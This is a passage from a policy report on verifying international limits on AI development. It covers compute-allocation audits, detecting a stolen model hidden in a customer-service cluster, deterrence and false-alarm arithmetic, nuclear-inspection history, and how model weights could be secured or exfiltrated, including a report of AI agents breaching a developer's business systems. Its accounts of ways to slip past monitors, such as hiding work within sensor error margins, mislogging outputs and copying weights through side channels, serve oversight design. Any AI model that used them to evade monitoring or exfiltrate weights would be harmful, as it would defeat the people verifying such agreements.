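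The layers that depend on people need no new hardware. They rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. People also make the technical layers harder to beat, because whoever designs a tampered chip or swaps a sensor might talk. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation could shrink these groups. A project that needs only a dozen trusted staff has far fewer potential whistleblowers. Projects in which AI does most of the AI research could become that small, and these are the projects that "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed MAIM, warns about.

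### When the tools could be ready

Two other reports broadly agree that inspection can work, but they would rely on different parts of it. *Mechanisms to Verify* emphasizes physical access. Inspectors could start visiting datacenters immediately, and it expects whistleblowers and interviews to be effective too, while most of the other methods need years of research. One promising exception is a secure processor beside each AI chip that could copy the contents of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

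Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on datacenter computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that algorithms improve quickly, that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss, and that an agreement must cover even secret military uses. They think engineers might build and install separate monitoring devices within months, but that new features inside chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips. They consider evidence from people less suitable as the only basis for an agreement.

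This last disagreement matters because whistleblowers, interviews and spies are the only layers available at short notice. An agreement made in a hurry would therefore depend on the evidence whose reliability is hardest to estimate.

Work in 2026 has made the designs more concrete. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a datacenter's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the datacenter's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside is harder, and operators would probably have to phase in those taps. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that a package of measures to obstruct training might take about a year to put in place.

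The equipment still has to be built. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable datacenter and fund research on verification. David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* on December 1, 2026, that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He adds that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting datacenters down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the datacenters to be switched on again.

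### Plan A's licensed datacenters

The most ambitious scheme of 2026 was Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of Plan A, describes the monitoring in three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, telling designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers and letting each other's auditors watch. Next, they locate all existing chips, using sales records and the fact that a datacenter the size of a small city is hard to hide. Finally, they move almost all the chips, old and new, into licensed datacenters called "whitesites", where each side's auditors check that the other side's monitoring equipment is in place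 and that nobody has tampered with it.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo claims that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large datacenters that states could declare. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The first figure describes how concentrated computing power is, and the second predicts how well a search would go. Both come from supporters of the plan, and neither shows what the chips are being used for. Even 1% of the world's AI chips would be a large number for a covert project.

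The cost looks modest. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new datacenter. Time is a tighter constraint. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology will take one to two years to prepare, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. On those figures, engineers would have to start almost immediately, and a program that took the full five years in Harack and colleagues' timetable would finish about three years after that date.

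Plan A also calls for far more openness than Baker and colleagues do. Kokotajlo wants developers to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though not their customers' conversations. Inspectors would then need much less cryptography. But the leading country would also have to give away the methods that keep it ahead, which is a lot to ask of a government worried about its lead. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

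### Accounts of how companies use their compute

Plan A needs two governments to agree, so the group has since worked on measures that could start inside one country. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requirements on how American companies divide up their compute, followed by international rules if they became feasible. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that, as a first step, companies regularly report how much compute they spend on AI research, safety research, serving customers and other uses, and that outside auditors check the reports.

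Lifland argues that nearly every attempt to slow AI development needs accounts of how compute is used, even when the rule doesn't mention compute. Suppose a company promises to wait three months before it uses a new model in its own research. The obvious ways to cheat are to run the model on chips the auditors don't know about or to describe the work as something else. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the company's account of it, and that the company has no hidden compute.

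Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into a procedure. A company logs each job's hours, chip type, user and, where relevant, model and data. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. About every two weeks, it might publish the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the "capabilities" category, picked at random in proportion to their compute. In their hypothetical example, a racing company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and about a fifth for serving customers. After a deliberate slowdown, it uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for customers.

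The weak point is sorting the jobs, because many projects make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capabilities research, but they admit they have no precise definition. A company could also have the forbidden work done on somebody else's chips.

They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. The disclosures divide a company's chip-hours into shares, so the 6% is most naturally read as the share of total compute that could be in the wrong category or missing from the accounts, not as the chance that a company cheats undetected.

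Whether a 6% error is small enough depends on the purpose. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal. If a company under that cap exploited the whole error, it would be spending 21% on capabilities, or 40% more than the rules allowed. That is still far below the 66% that a racing company spends, so the accounts would be good evidence that the company had slowed down.

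They would be poor evidence that it had no forbidden project. The same percentage error covers more computing at a larger company, and at one with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is the computing capacity of 60,000 H100s. In thirty days at full capacity, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips over several months as large-scale, so a secret project that is very large by their standard could fall within the margin of error of an excellent audit.

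### A stolen model in a customer-service cluster

The case that most worries skeptics, a copied model, is a good test of this approach. Suppose a state steals the weights of its rival's best model and runs them on a declared cluster of 5,000 chips that is supposed to answer customers' questions for a telephone company.

Counting chips would not reveal the stolen model. Every chip is in its place and no seal has been broken, so a certificate of the chips' number and location would be true. Power readings would not help much either. They may distinguish training from ordinary use, but the stolen model and the telephone company's chatbot are both in ordinary use, and the readings are too coarse to identify a particular kind of work.

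A limit on connections would at least restrict what the thief could do next. *Mechanisms to Verify* suggests letting small groups of chips, 128 for instance, communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry text but not the volume of data that chips exchange during a large training run. The thief could use the stolen model but would struggle to build a stronger one from it on those chips. Inspectors could enforce the limit without reading any code.

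To discover the model itself, inspectors have to check the work. If the operator logs the stolen model's answers as the chatbot's, inspectors can pick logged answers at random, put the same questions to the approved chatbot and see whether the answers match. When a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors test k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 3% of the entries are false, a hundred tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the test can reliably tell the two models apart and that the thief logs the stolen model's work, which a careful thief would not do.

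Inspectors would then have to notice the missing hours. The stolen model uses 3% of the cluster's computing, equivalent to 150 chips. If the sensors are accurate only to within 5%, that use falls within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues say sensors are unlikely to catch small deployments of a leading model, and whistleblowers are also unlikely to, because so few people need to know. They think network taps and features inside the chips might do better, since both could give inspectors a direct view of the code and data.

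*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system of that sort. Taps would record traffic, and inspectors would examine random samples of the records in an isolated environment. They could use this evidence to establish when and on what hardware each run of a model took place, and to check that a datacenter ran only approved models. Both sides would have to trust some analog parts, which either can inspect, but they would not have to trust the same digital equipment, because different machines repeat the calculations and compare the answers. The stolen model in the example would show up as unapproved even if it used few chips, as long as the taps covered all the relevant traffic.

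The thief could also declare the stolen model as its own work and ask for approval. Inspectors would then test the model and refuse approval if its abilities exceeded the agreed limit. If it passed, the model would be allowed under the agreement, and the theft would be a matter for the police or intelligence agencies.

The skeptics are right that a count of chips cannot replace a certificate about models, at least when the danger comes from a few copies of an existing model. But tracking chips still limits a thief, who can run the model on 150 chips without exceeding the sensors' margin of error, but not on 5,000. How reassuring that is depends on how much harm a model can do on 150 chips.

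### Drawing the red line at the chips

Checking workloads needs newer technology and deeper access to secrets than any other part of the scheme. Abecassis's earlier red lines would avoid much of it. If the forbidden act is making advanced chips, or gathering too many of them in one place, a rival only has to notice a factory or a very large building, which it can do long before the chips have trained anything. It doesn't have to know which model is running.

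His approach also relies on methods that states could use now. Inspectors can already visit sites and satellites can photograph them, but the tools for telling a customer-service cluster from a secret research project are still in development. A limit on chips also leaves states much less room to push past it in small steps, because the parties can state it as a number.

A strict limit on chips would cost developers much more, though. Telephone companies and hospitals use the same chips as a project to build superintelligence, so the limit would stop a great deal of harmless and profitable work. It could also make violations more tempting. In the earlier example, where a forbidden project was worth five times as much as a permitted one, rivals had to stop more than 82% of forbidden projects. If a tighter limit reduced the value of the permitted project until the forbidden one was worth twenty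 times as much, they would have to stop more than 95%. Abecassis's argument therefore depends on an early red line improving monitoring by enough to outweigh the added temptation. That is plausible for chip factories and huge datacenters, but less so for a few thousand chips in an ordinary warehouse.

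## The reply that deterrence needs a good chance of detection, not certainty

Inspectors who count chips and sample logs would still miss some cheating. Some defenders of certificates accept this but doubt that it matters as much as skeptics think. They argue that to deter a rival, a government only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, and that a certificate is one piece of evidence among several for that purpose. Deterrence doesn't require assurance, meaning near-certainty that no violation is taking place. In a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese and Western researchers likewise expect verification to give countries only "greater confidence" that others are keeping their commitments.

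### What a certificate adds to spying

A rival that receives no certificates still has satellites, hackers and informants, so the fair comparison is between espionage alone and espionage plus certificates. Suppose the rival starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a particular project breaks the agreed limits. Its spies would notice 40% of cheating projects and wrongly suspect 20% of honest ones. If they find nothing suspicious, the chance that the project is cheating falls to

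(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 3.8%.

Now suppose inspectors on site would catch 90% of cheats and wrongly flag 10% of honest projects. If they find nothing, the same calculation puts the chance of cheating at 0.6%, or about one in 170. These numbers are invented, but they show that a fallible certificate can reassure a rival much more than spying that finds nothing.

Inspection also makes cheating riskier. Even inspectors who caught only half of all cheats would raise the chance of detection from 40% with spying alone to 70%, provided they also caught half of the cheats that spies missed. The gain would shrink if the rival trusted certificates enough to cut back on spying.

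Nuclear inspectors already depend on spies in this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), whose author later led the RAND paper on six layers of evidence, finds that the IAEA learns of suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. The inspectors can then visit and take samples. Baker suggests that their findings are more credible abroad than one government's secret and possibly biased evidence.

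### When cheating does not pay

Let p be the chance that the rival finds the cheating in time and stops it. Let G be what the cheat gains by succeeding and C what it loses by failing, both measured against what it would have had if it had complied. On average, cheating brings in (1 − p)G − pC. It therefore does not pay when

p > G/(G + C).

The earlier comparison between a permitted project worth V and a forbidden one worth W fits this formula. A successful cheat gains W − V, while a cheat that loses everything is worse off by V. If W is five times V, p must exceed 80%. (The earlier figure was 82% because rivals were also attacking a tenth of the permitted projects.)

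A long project gives inspectors many chances to discover it, so no single inspection has to provide the chance of detection that deterrence requires. With an independent 10% chance of discovery each month, the chance of at least one discovery in a year is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. The table shows how long such checks would take to reach the required level if every discovery led to the project's defeat.

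| Gain from success compared with loss from failure | p must exceed | Monthly checks needed at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 7 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 22 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 44 |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% | 66 |

The assumption that checks are independent is generous. Suppose there is an even chance that the cheat has found a hiding place the inspectors can never see into, and that otherwise the inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the project each month. The average chance of discovery in the first month is still 10%, but the chance over a year is only 47%, and it can never exceed 50%. Adding different kinds of checks therefore helps more than repeating one check many times. Fast projects are also harder to catch. Even with independent checks, a project that needs only three months faces a 27% chance of discovery.

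Detection is also only part of p. If the rival has a 90% chance of finding the violation in time, a 90% chance of deciding to act and a 90% chance of carrying out the sabotage successfully, p is 73%. Certain detection would raise it only to 81%. Baker recounts, for example, that IAEA inspectors discovered North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but the diplomacy that followed did not keep the country from getting the bomb.

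The political scientist Michael Mazarr, whose work on deterrence Abecassis used in his critique of MAIM, thinks a state probably wouldn't decide to attack, and that an attack would probably fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also finds it hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's progress that would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more fragile, partly because a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Better certificates would help with Mazarr's doubts about evidence but would not make an attack easier.

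### If the prize is lasting dominance

Skeptics can fairly reply that superintelligence may belong at the bottom of the table. If success would bring permanent dominance over every rival, G could be hundreds of times larger than any loss from sabotage. The required p would then approach certainty, and deterrence would need assurance.

The rejoinder is awkward for MAIM's defenders because their own case assumes a prize of that size. They need it to explain why anyone would risk sabotaging a nuclear power's datacenters, but it also makes cheating more tempting. Daley sees a similar problem with getting certificates at all, because a leader that expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to join a scheme that would warn its rivals.

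There are several reasons to think G is smaller than this, but the most obvious one does little to support MAIM. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that offers absolute hegemony. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare likewise predicts that AI-based military capabilities will spread quickly and that a temporary lead will bring only minimal rewards. If these predictions are right, a moderate chance of detection may deter cheating, but there is also much less need to threaten sabotage.

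The risk of losing control of the AI reduces G but doesn't solve the problem. RAND has published a formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which states weigh the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. Suppose dominance would be worth 99 times C, but a state sees a one-in-three chance of losing control of its own AI and would count that as an equally large loss. Then G is two-thirds of 99 minus one-third of 99, or 33, and the required p falls from 99% to 97%. If the state sees a one-in-two chance, G is zero and no deterrence is needed. Small changes in a leader's fear of losing control could therefore matter more than large improvements in inspection, but the leaders most likely to cheat are those most confident of staying in control.

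Part of G may come from a state's fear that its rival is cheating and will get there first. Baker lists this among the ways weak verification encourages violations. Certificates that cover both countries reduce that motive and also raise the chance of detection. A one-sided scheme would lack the first benefit.

Rivals could also try to increase C. To lower the required p from 99% to 90%, they would have to make failure eleven times as damaging. They would need to threaten far more than the loss of the project, such as sanctions or attacks on assets unrelated to AI. These threats are at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder and are the hardest to believe.

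Making a country harder to hurt would reduce what a rival could gain by dominating it. Mazarr would protect critical infrastructure, prepare society to work through disruption and preserve the ability to retaliate. He would also hide, disperse and harden AI facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want a more resilient AI ecosystem, because they think the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage drives an all-out race. Under MAIM, some of these measures strengthen deterrence and others can weaken it. A power grid that can survive an AI-assisted attack lowers the attacker's G. But a datacenter that can survive sabotage also lowers p, since its owner could be the cheater.

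### When halting costs as much as sabotage

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raise an objection that applies even when the prize is modest. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses its AI program whether it halts development or suffers a successful MAIM attack, so it might as well keep going and hope to escape attack.

If, as the objection holds, compliance leaves the state with nothing, then a state caught cheating is no worse off than one that complies, so C is zero and the required detection rate, G/(G + C), equals 1. Anything less than certain detection would then fail to deter, and even certain detection would leave the state indifferent between cheating and complying.

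Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals would apply pressure in stages and reserve their harshest threats for especially risky methods, above all AI research with no humans involved. This might steer the state toward less risky methods. Even if nobody attacked it, the state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it hardened its project and rejected demands for transparency, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intent. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that any state expecting such a response would pursue dominance at all costs.

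Most of this concerns slowing a racer down rather than deterring it, and the belief that no state would race at all costs is close to the point in dispute. Certificates offer a better answer to the RAND objection, which is strongest against a total halt. Under a certification scheme, a compliant state keeps its customers, its medical research and whatever else the limits allow, and it stands to lose all of that if rivals attack. C is then at least the value of the permitted work, which is a reason to set the limits no tighter than safety requires.

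That answer assumes that sabotage does lasting damage. If it only delays the cheat by a few months and ruins some chips, C is small again, and the cheat can make another attempt. Repetition helps inspectors during a long project, but in this case it helps the cheat. Even if a rival stops 90% of attempts, a state that makes seven independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once.

The RAND authors also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the pursuit of total dominance better, and that sabotage in response would be self-defense. They expect international norms to shift as governments grasp the danger. Whether norms shift affects how well deterrence works, as well as the ethics, because a government is less likely to carry out an attack it considers illegitimate.

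### Vague red lines and exact certificates

A deterrent threat that works by changing a rival's odds doesn't need an exact trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines by pointing to the law and to the undefined threshold for a nuclear response to cyberattacks. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" behavior without defining it. Tax law mostly avoids such standards, and Hendrycks and Khoja think this makes it particularly fragile.

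They do think a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's expectations, so they want governments to keep discussing how they would react to particular developments. If talks fail, a mild act of sabotage can show that a line has been crossed. They also reject holding MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, so it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

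However, ambiguity also harms honest developers. Suppose a company plans to expand in ten steps and knows only that a rival will attack at one of them, with each step equally likely. Taking the first three steps carries a 30% risk of attack. That risk may discourage a reckless company, but a harmless one faces it too, and a state that expects to be attacked even if it complies has less reason to comply.

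Governments could combine exact certificates with vague threats. They could agree on a numerical limit below which a certified project is safe from attack, without saying how far above it a project could go before provoking one. Developers would then know how to stay safe, and those who exceeded the limit could not calculate how much further they could go. The limit would still encourage the hair-splitting that Hendrycks and Khoja dislike in tax law, so negotiators would have to set it well below anything dangerous.

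### Most alarms may be false

A good chance of catching cheats is not enough if inspectors also accuse too many honest projects. Suppose 5% of 1,000 certified projects are cheating, and the inspectors, as in the earlier example, catch 90% of cheats and wrongly flag 10% of honest projects.

| | Cheating | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors raise an alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Inspectors find nothing | 5 | 855 | 860 |
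| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are true. Clean results are much more trustworthy, since 855 of the 860 cleared projects are honest. A test can therefore reassure a rival even if its alarms are too unreliable to justify an attack.

If a rival sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its victims would be innocent. Deterrence might still work in theory, because with a 90% risk of sabotage for cheats and a 10% risk for honest developers, the earlier formula favors compliance as long as the forbidden project is worth less than nine times the permitted one. But the rival would have attacked 95 innocent projects, and any of those attacks could start a wider conflict. Arnold warned in AI Frontiers of needless sabotage when states misread ordinary activity, and in this example even a test that most people would call accurate leads to it.

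Frequent testing makes the problem of false alarms worse. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm in the same way that they raise the chance of catching a cheat. An honest project that faces a 10% chance of a false alarm every month has a 72% chance of at least one within a year. A MAIM agreement would cover far fewer than 1,000 projects, but at that rate, monthly tests of even 19 honest projects would produce about 23 false alarms a year.

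An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone considers an attack. Baker describes a similar approach to finding secret nuclear sites, in which cheap methods with many false positives pick out suspects and more expensive, more reliable methods determine which are real. If inspectors ran a second, independent and equally accurate test on the 140 flagged projects, it would on average flag about 40 cheats and 10 honest projects again, so 81% of confirmed alarms would be true. The second test would also reduce the share of cheats caught from 90% to 81% and add some delay. According to a 2011 Carnegie Endowment analysis of nuclear disarmament, discrepancies should be expected in the records even of states that comply faithfully, and inspectors should be able to demand access to a suspect site to investigate.

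How a government interprets an alarm depends on what it already believed. An analyst who thought 5% of projects were cheating should put the chance that a flagged project is guilty at 32%, while one who started at 50% should put it at 90%. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a 1980s chapter on nuclear arms control, gives a similar example in which satellites count missile launchers in a random sample of shelters, and the same count can confirm either compliance or cheating. It also describes some American politicians whom no certificate would have reassured, because during the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s they took the lack of evidence of large Soviet deployments as a sign that deployments were imminent.

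Leaders can also disbelieve a true alarm. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda recounts that American aircraft picked up radioactive particles after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether these came from a bomb or an accident. President Truman seems to have remained doubtful well beyond that year. A threat of sabotage that depends on leaders promptly believing an alarm would have failed in that case, even though the detectors worked.

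### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year arose because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. A complete test ban therefore needed inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to such visits in a letter to Kennedy on December 19, 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

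Neither three visits nor seven would have come close to ensuring that inspectors caught a test. If 50 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and one was a bomb, inspectors choosing at random would visit the right site 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. Those chances would deter a cheat only if the harm from being discovered was about sixteen times the value of the test with three visits, or six times with seven. Other intelligence would have improved the odds by helping inspectors choose the likeliest sites, and nobody knows how many tremors there would have been. Still, the difference between the two offers was small compared with the uncertainty that remained under either.

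The negotiators eventually got around the problem by narrowing the agreement. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. An AI agreement could likewise cover only very large datacenters, but it would then permit whatever smaller ones can do.

Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley uses, concludes that monitoring technology alone cannot determine what counts as adequate verification. Instruments have known limits and tests have error rates, but politicians decide which remaining risks to accept. In the test-ban debate, one real worry was that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated the possibility as enough reason to reject a ban. Supporters pointed out that such a cavity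 would be hard to build and that a state would face consequences if discovered. Daley expects the same fight over AI, with some demands for better verification serving mainly to kill an agreement.

How much verification governments demand is partly a political choice. SIPRI reports that President Nixon told his negotiators to insist on on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, a condition he must have known Moscow was unlikely to accept. In other cases governments have settled for very little. The US Senate ratified the Biological Weapons Convention although negotiators had judged throughout that it would be hard to verify, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) notes. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept a large germ-weapons program, so accepting weak verification had real consequences. The journal also observes that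 Washington would ordinarily demand far less verification from the United Kingdom than from North Korea.

Panda and McKeon advise people working on AI verification to avoid worst-case thinking. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because the more serious a technology's possible consequences, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the worst ones. American planners, for example, never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In this report's terms, a worst-case planner treats G as unlimited, so any detection rate below 100% looks inadequate. That is sensible if one missed project really would decide the future. But it would be disastrous if it led a government to reject a 90% chance of catching a cheat and rely instead on the 40% chance its spies offer.

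### What the nuclear record supports

Baker's review covers three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet and later American-Russian arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. The global sensor network for detecting nuclear explosions picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. Seven non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty pursued nuclear weapons, but none acquired them while still a member. No state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards.

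Older and weaker systems did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA failed to notice under its original safeguards, which focused on declared sites. Some negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find anything hidden and report it. Still, deterrence by detection partly worked, in that the cheats avoided the places inspectors watched closely and built elsewhere, as one would expect from people weighing their chances of being caught.

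The good record of the stronger systems is less conclusive than it looks, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations, by Baker's count. A system that caught only half of all violations would still have one chance in eight of catching three out of three. The small number of attempts could mean that the systems deter well, or that few states wanted to cheat. Undiscovered violations would also be missing from the record, although Baker thinks there are probably not many, since states that build nuclear weapons usually want others to know.

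Nuclear weapons also offered a smaller prize than the one MAIM is meant to stop any state from winning. The American monopoly lasted four years, and arms control later worked between powers that, as Daley notes, had partly accepted parity and their own vulnerability. So the record is good evidence that fallible inspection can help restrain states when G is moderate, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the prize might end the competition for good.

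The IAEA also had the chance to learn from a near miss. Iraq ran its secret program in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and the outside world discovered how far the program had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had not yet finished its bomb, so the agency was still able to start using powers it had neglected and negotiate new ones with dozens of countries.

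## Do certified models stay where they were inspected and as they were inspected?

Iraq's secret nuclear program did not change the material that inspectors had already counted at declared sites. A certified AI model is more vulnerable because it can be leaked or fine-tuned after inspection. The evidence is strong for some kinds of leak and fine-tuning and rather weak for others, though skeptics tend to treat leaks and fine-tuning as equally fatal to certificates.

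### Keeping weights from a capable state

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale, with five security levels defined by the attackers a developer could keep out. A summary with the same title from Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct routes to the weights at 38. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At level 5, a developer could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A model that might decide the contest between two great powers would certainly be a top priority, so level 5 is the one that matters for MAIM.

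Developers seem to be well short of it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Laboratories don't publish their levels, so this is one informed person's estimate. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 experts, also concludes that AI datacenters are not on track to be secure against advanced states. It adds that foreign powers frequently break into even high-security government systems.

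Protecting models against theft by states will take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 measures and aims for that level of protection by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because operators have to plan those furthest ahead. IFP has proposed a national "sprint" to the same level. Until such an effort succeeds, an inspector who certifies a leading model should assume that a determined rival may already have a copy.

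Recent incidents have involved the outer defenses. Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) that in October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. They reached pay details, meeting notes and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that the agents did not reach source code or model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. Earlier in the year, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a small group of unauthorized people had been using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release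 publicly. That story was about use of the model, not possession of its weights.

In the Cathedral episode, a startup got inside within hours, even though it is much weaker than a state intelligence service. But a sensible developer protects its weights far better than its payroll, and the episode is little evidence either way on whether the defenses around the weights would hold. A lack of known thefts wouldn't be very reassuring, because the owner may never notice one, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024.

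### How long a copy takes

The size of the weights does help the defender. A model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 560 billion bits. At 5 kilobits a second, copying it would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. The table gives copying times for faster connections and for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

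| Speed of the connection | 70 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits a second | 3.5 years | 142 years |
| 100 kilobits a second | 65 days | 7 years |
| 10 megabits a second | 16 hours | 26 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 9 minutes | 6 hours |

The 5-kilobit figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The study proposes using shielding, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to limit secret transmissions out of a guarded datacenter to a few kilobits a second, for less than 1% of the cost of the computers inside. The estimate is based on a three-week survey of existing research, and the design has not been built.

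The study is useful here because it treats the datacenter's owner as the potential cheat, one who has agreed to monitoring but will exploit any gap that carries little risk of detection. It therefore covers a developer that secretly copies its own model to an undeclared site. Because the owner loses if it is caught even once, MIRI has reason to think that the inspectors have the advantage, unlike defenders in ordinary computer security, who lose if one attack gets through.

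The lower rows of the table show why the monitors must cover every exit. An owner with one unwatched business connection can copy a model out in minutes or hours, and an employee who can leave with a storage drive can carry one out by hand. Monitors also cannot undo a copy that the owner made before the inspectors installed them. The scheme might therefore protect a model that a developer trains from scratch in a monitored building, but it comes too late for models that already exist.

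Weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind them. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or read it out over the phone. A later RAND report warns that insights about algorithms can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### When developers publish the weights

No security level will keep a model in place if its developer wants it to spread. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so copying them is lawful and requires no espionage. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

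These models are not far behind. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published its weights on November 4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a combined index of tests and the release of the open model's weights. Major open releases since 2024 have mostly trailed by two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released. On December 3, it was still the best open model, but was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

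Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public tests may therefore overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. All these figures leave out closed models that laboratories have built but not released, so the full gap is larger.

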